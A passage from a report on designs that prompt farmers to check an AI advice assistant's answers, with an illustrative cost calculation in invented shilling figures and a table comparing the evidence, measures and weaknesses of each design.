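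Pauses are also less efficient when the assistant is more accurate. The simulated assistant in the experiment was right at most 71 percent of the time, so if pauses fell at random, about one in three or four would come before a wrong answer. With an assistant that is right 95 percent of the time, only one in 20 would, and users would wait 200 seconds for each wrong answer they had a chance to reconsider, compared with about 34 seconds in the experiment. High trust in such an assistant may also be justified, in which case a pause triggered by trust alone would mostly interrupt people who are right to accept its answers.

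### More checking and fewer users

Any design that reminds users of errors may drive some users away, and those who leave lose the good advice too. To see how many lost users extra checking can justify, suppose a right answer earns a farmer 200 shillings more than their own judgement would, a wrong one earns 1,000 less, and 5 percent of answers are wrong. A farmer who follows every answer unchecked gains an average of 140 shillings per answer. One who pays 20 shillings per answer for a perfect check, and uses their own judgement when it finds an error, gains 170.

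On these invented figures, getting a user to start checking is therefore worth 30 shillings an answer, while losing a user who doesn't check costs 140. To break even, the design has to get about five users to start checking for each one it drives away. A 3-point fall in use, roughly what the extra calls caused in Karnataka, would need a 14-point rise in checking to offset it.

At higher stakes, however, farmers who follow the advice unchecked would be better off if they stopped using it. If a wrong answer costs them 5,000 shillings, they lose an average of 60 shillings per answer. Strong reminders are therefore easier to justify for pesticide doses than for planting tips. But this assumes that people who stop using the advice fall back on their own judgement, and some will instead turn to a dealer whose advice is worse.

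To measure this trade-off, a trial would have to count both the users who check and those who leave. Of the designs below, only the training on seed packets was tested in a field trial where researchers asked farmers whether they had been able to check.

| Design | Kind of evidence | What the best study measured | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in a quick check | Field trial | Whether farmers said they could check their seed | Many trained farmers still didn't check |
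| Calls explaining uncertainty | Field trial | Calls answered | Users tire of the calls |
| Flags on doubtful answers | Laboratory | Searches and clicks on links | Unflagged errors get less attention |
| Withheld answers | Laboratory test on photos | Wrong advice to spray | Delay, and fewer reasons to check |
| Planted errors | Laboratory, with limited airport data | Rare targets found | Deception, and little help with other kinds of error |
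| Reports of what was right | Laboratory | Whether people followed the adviser | The truth can be expensive to find |
| Friction that varies with trust | Laboratory | Wrong answers accepted | The service has to know the user's trust |
| Expert sign-off | Small field pilot without a comparison group | Farmers' stated trust | May replace the farmer's own check |
| Random audits | Argument only | None | Slow for small services |
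| General AI literacy | Argument only | None | Any gains may fade after errors |
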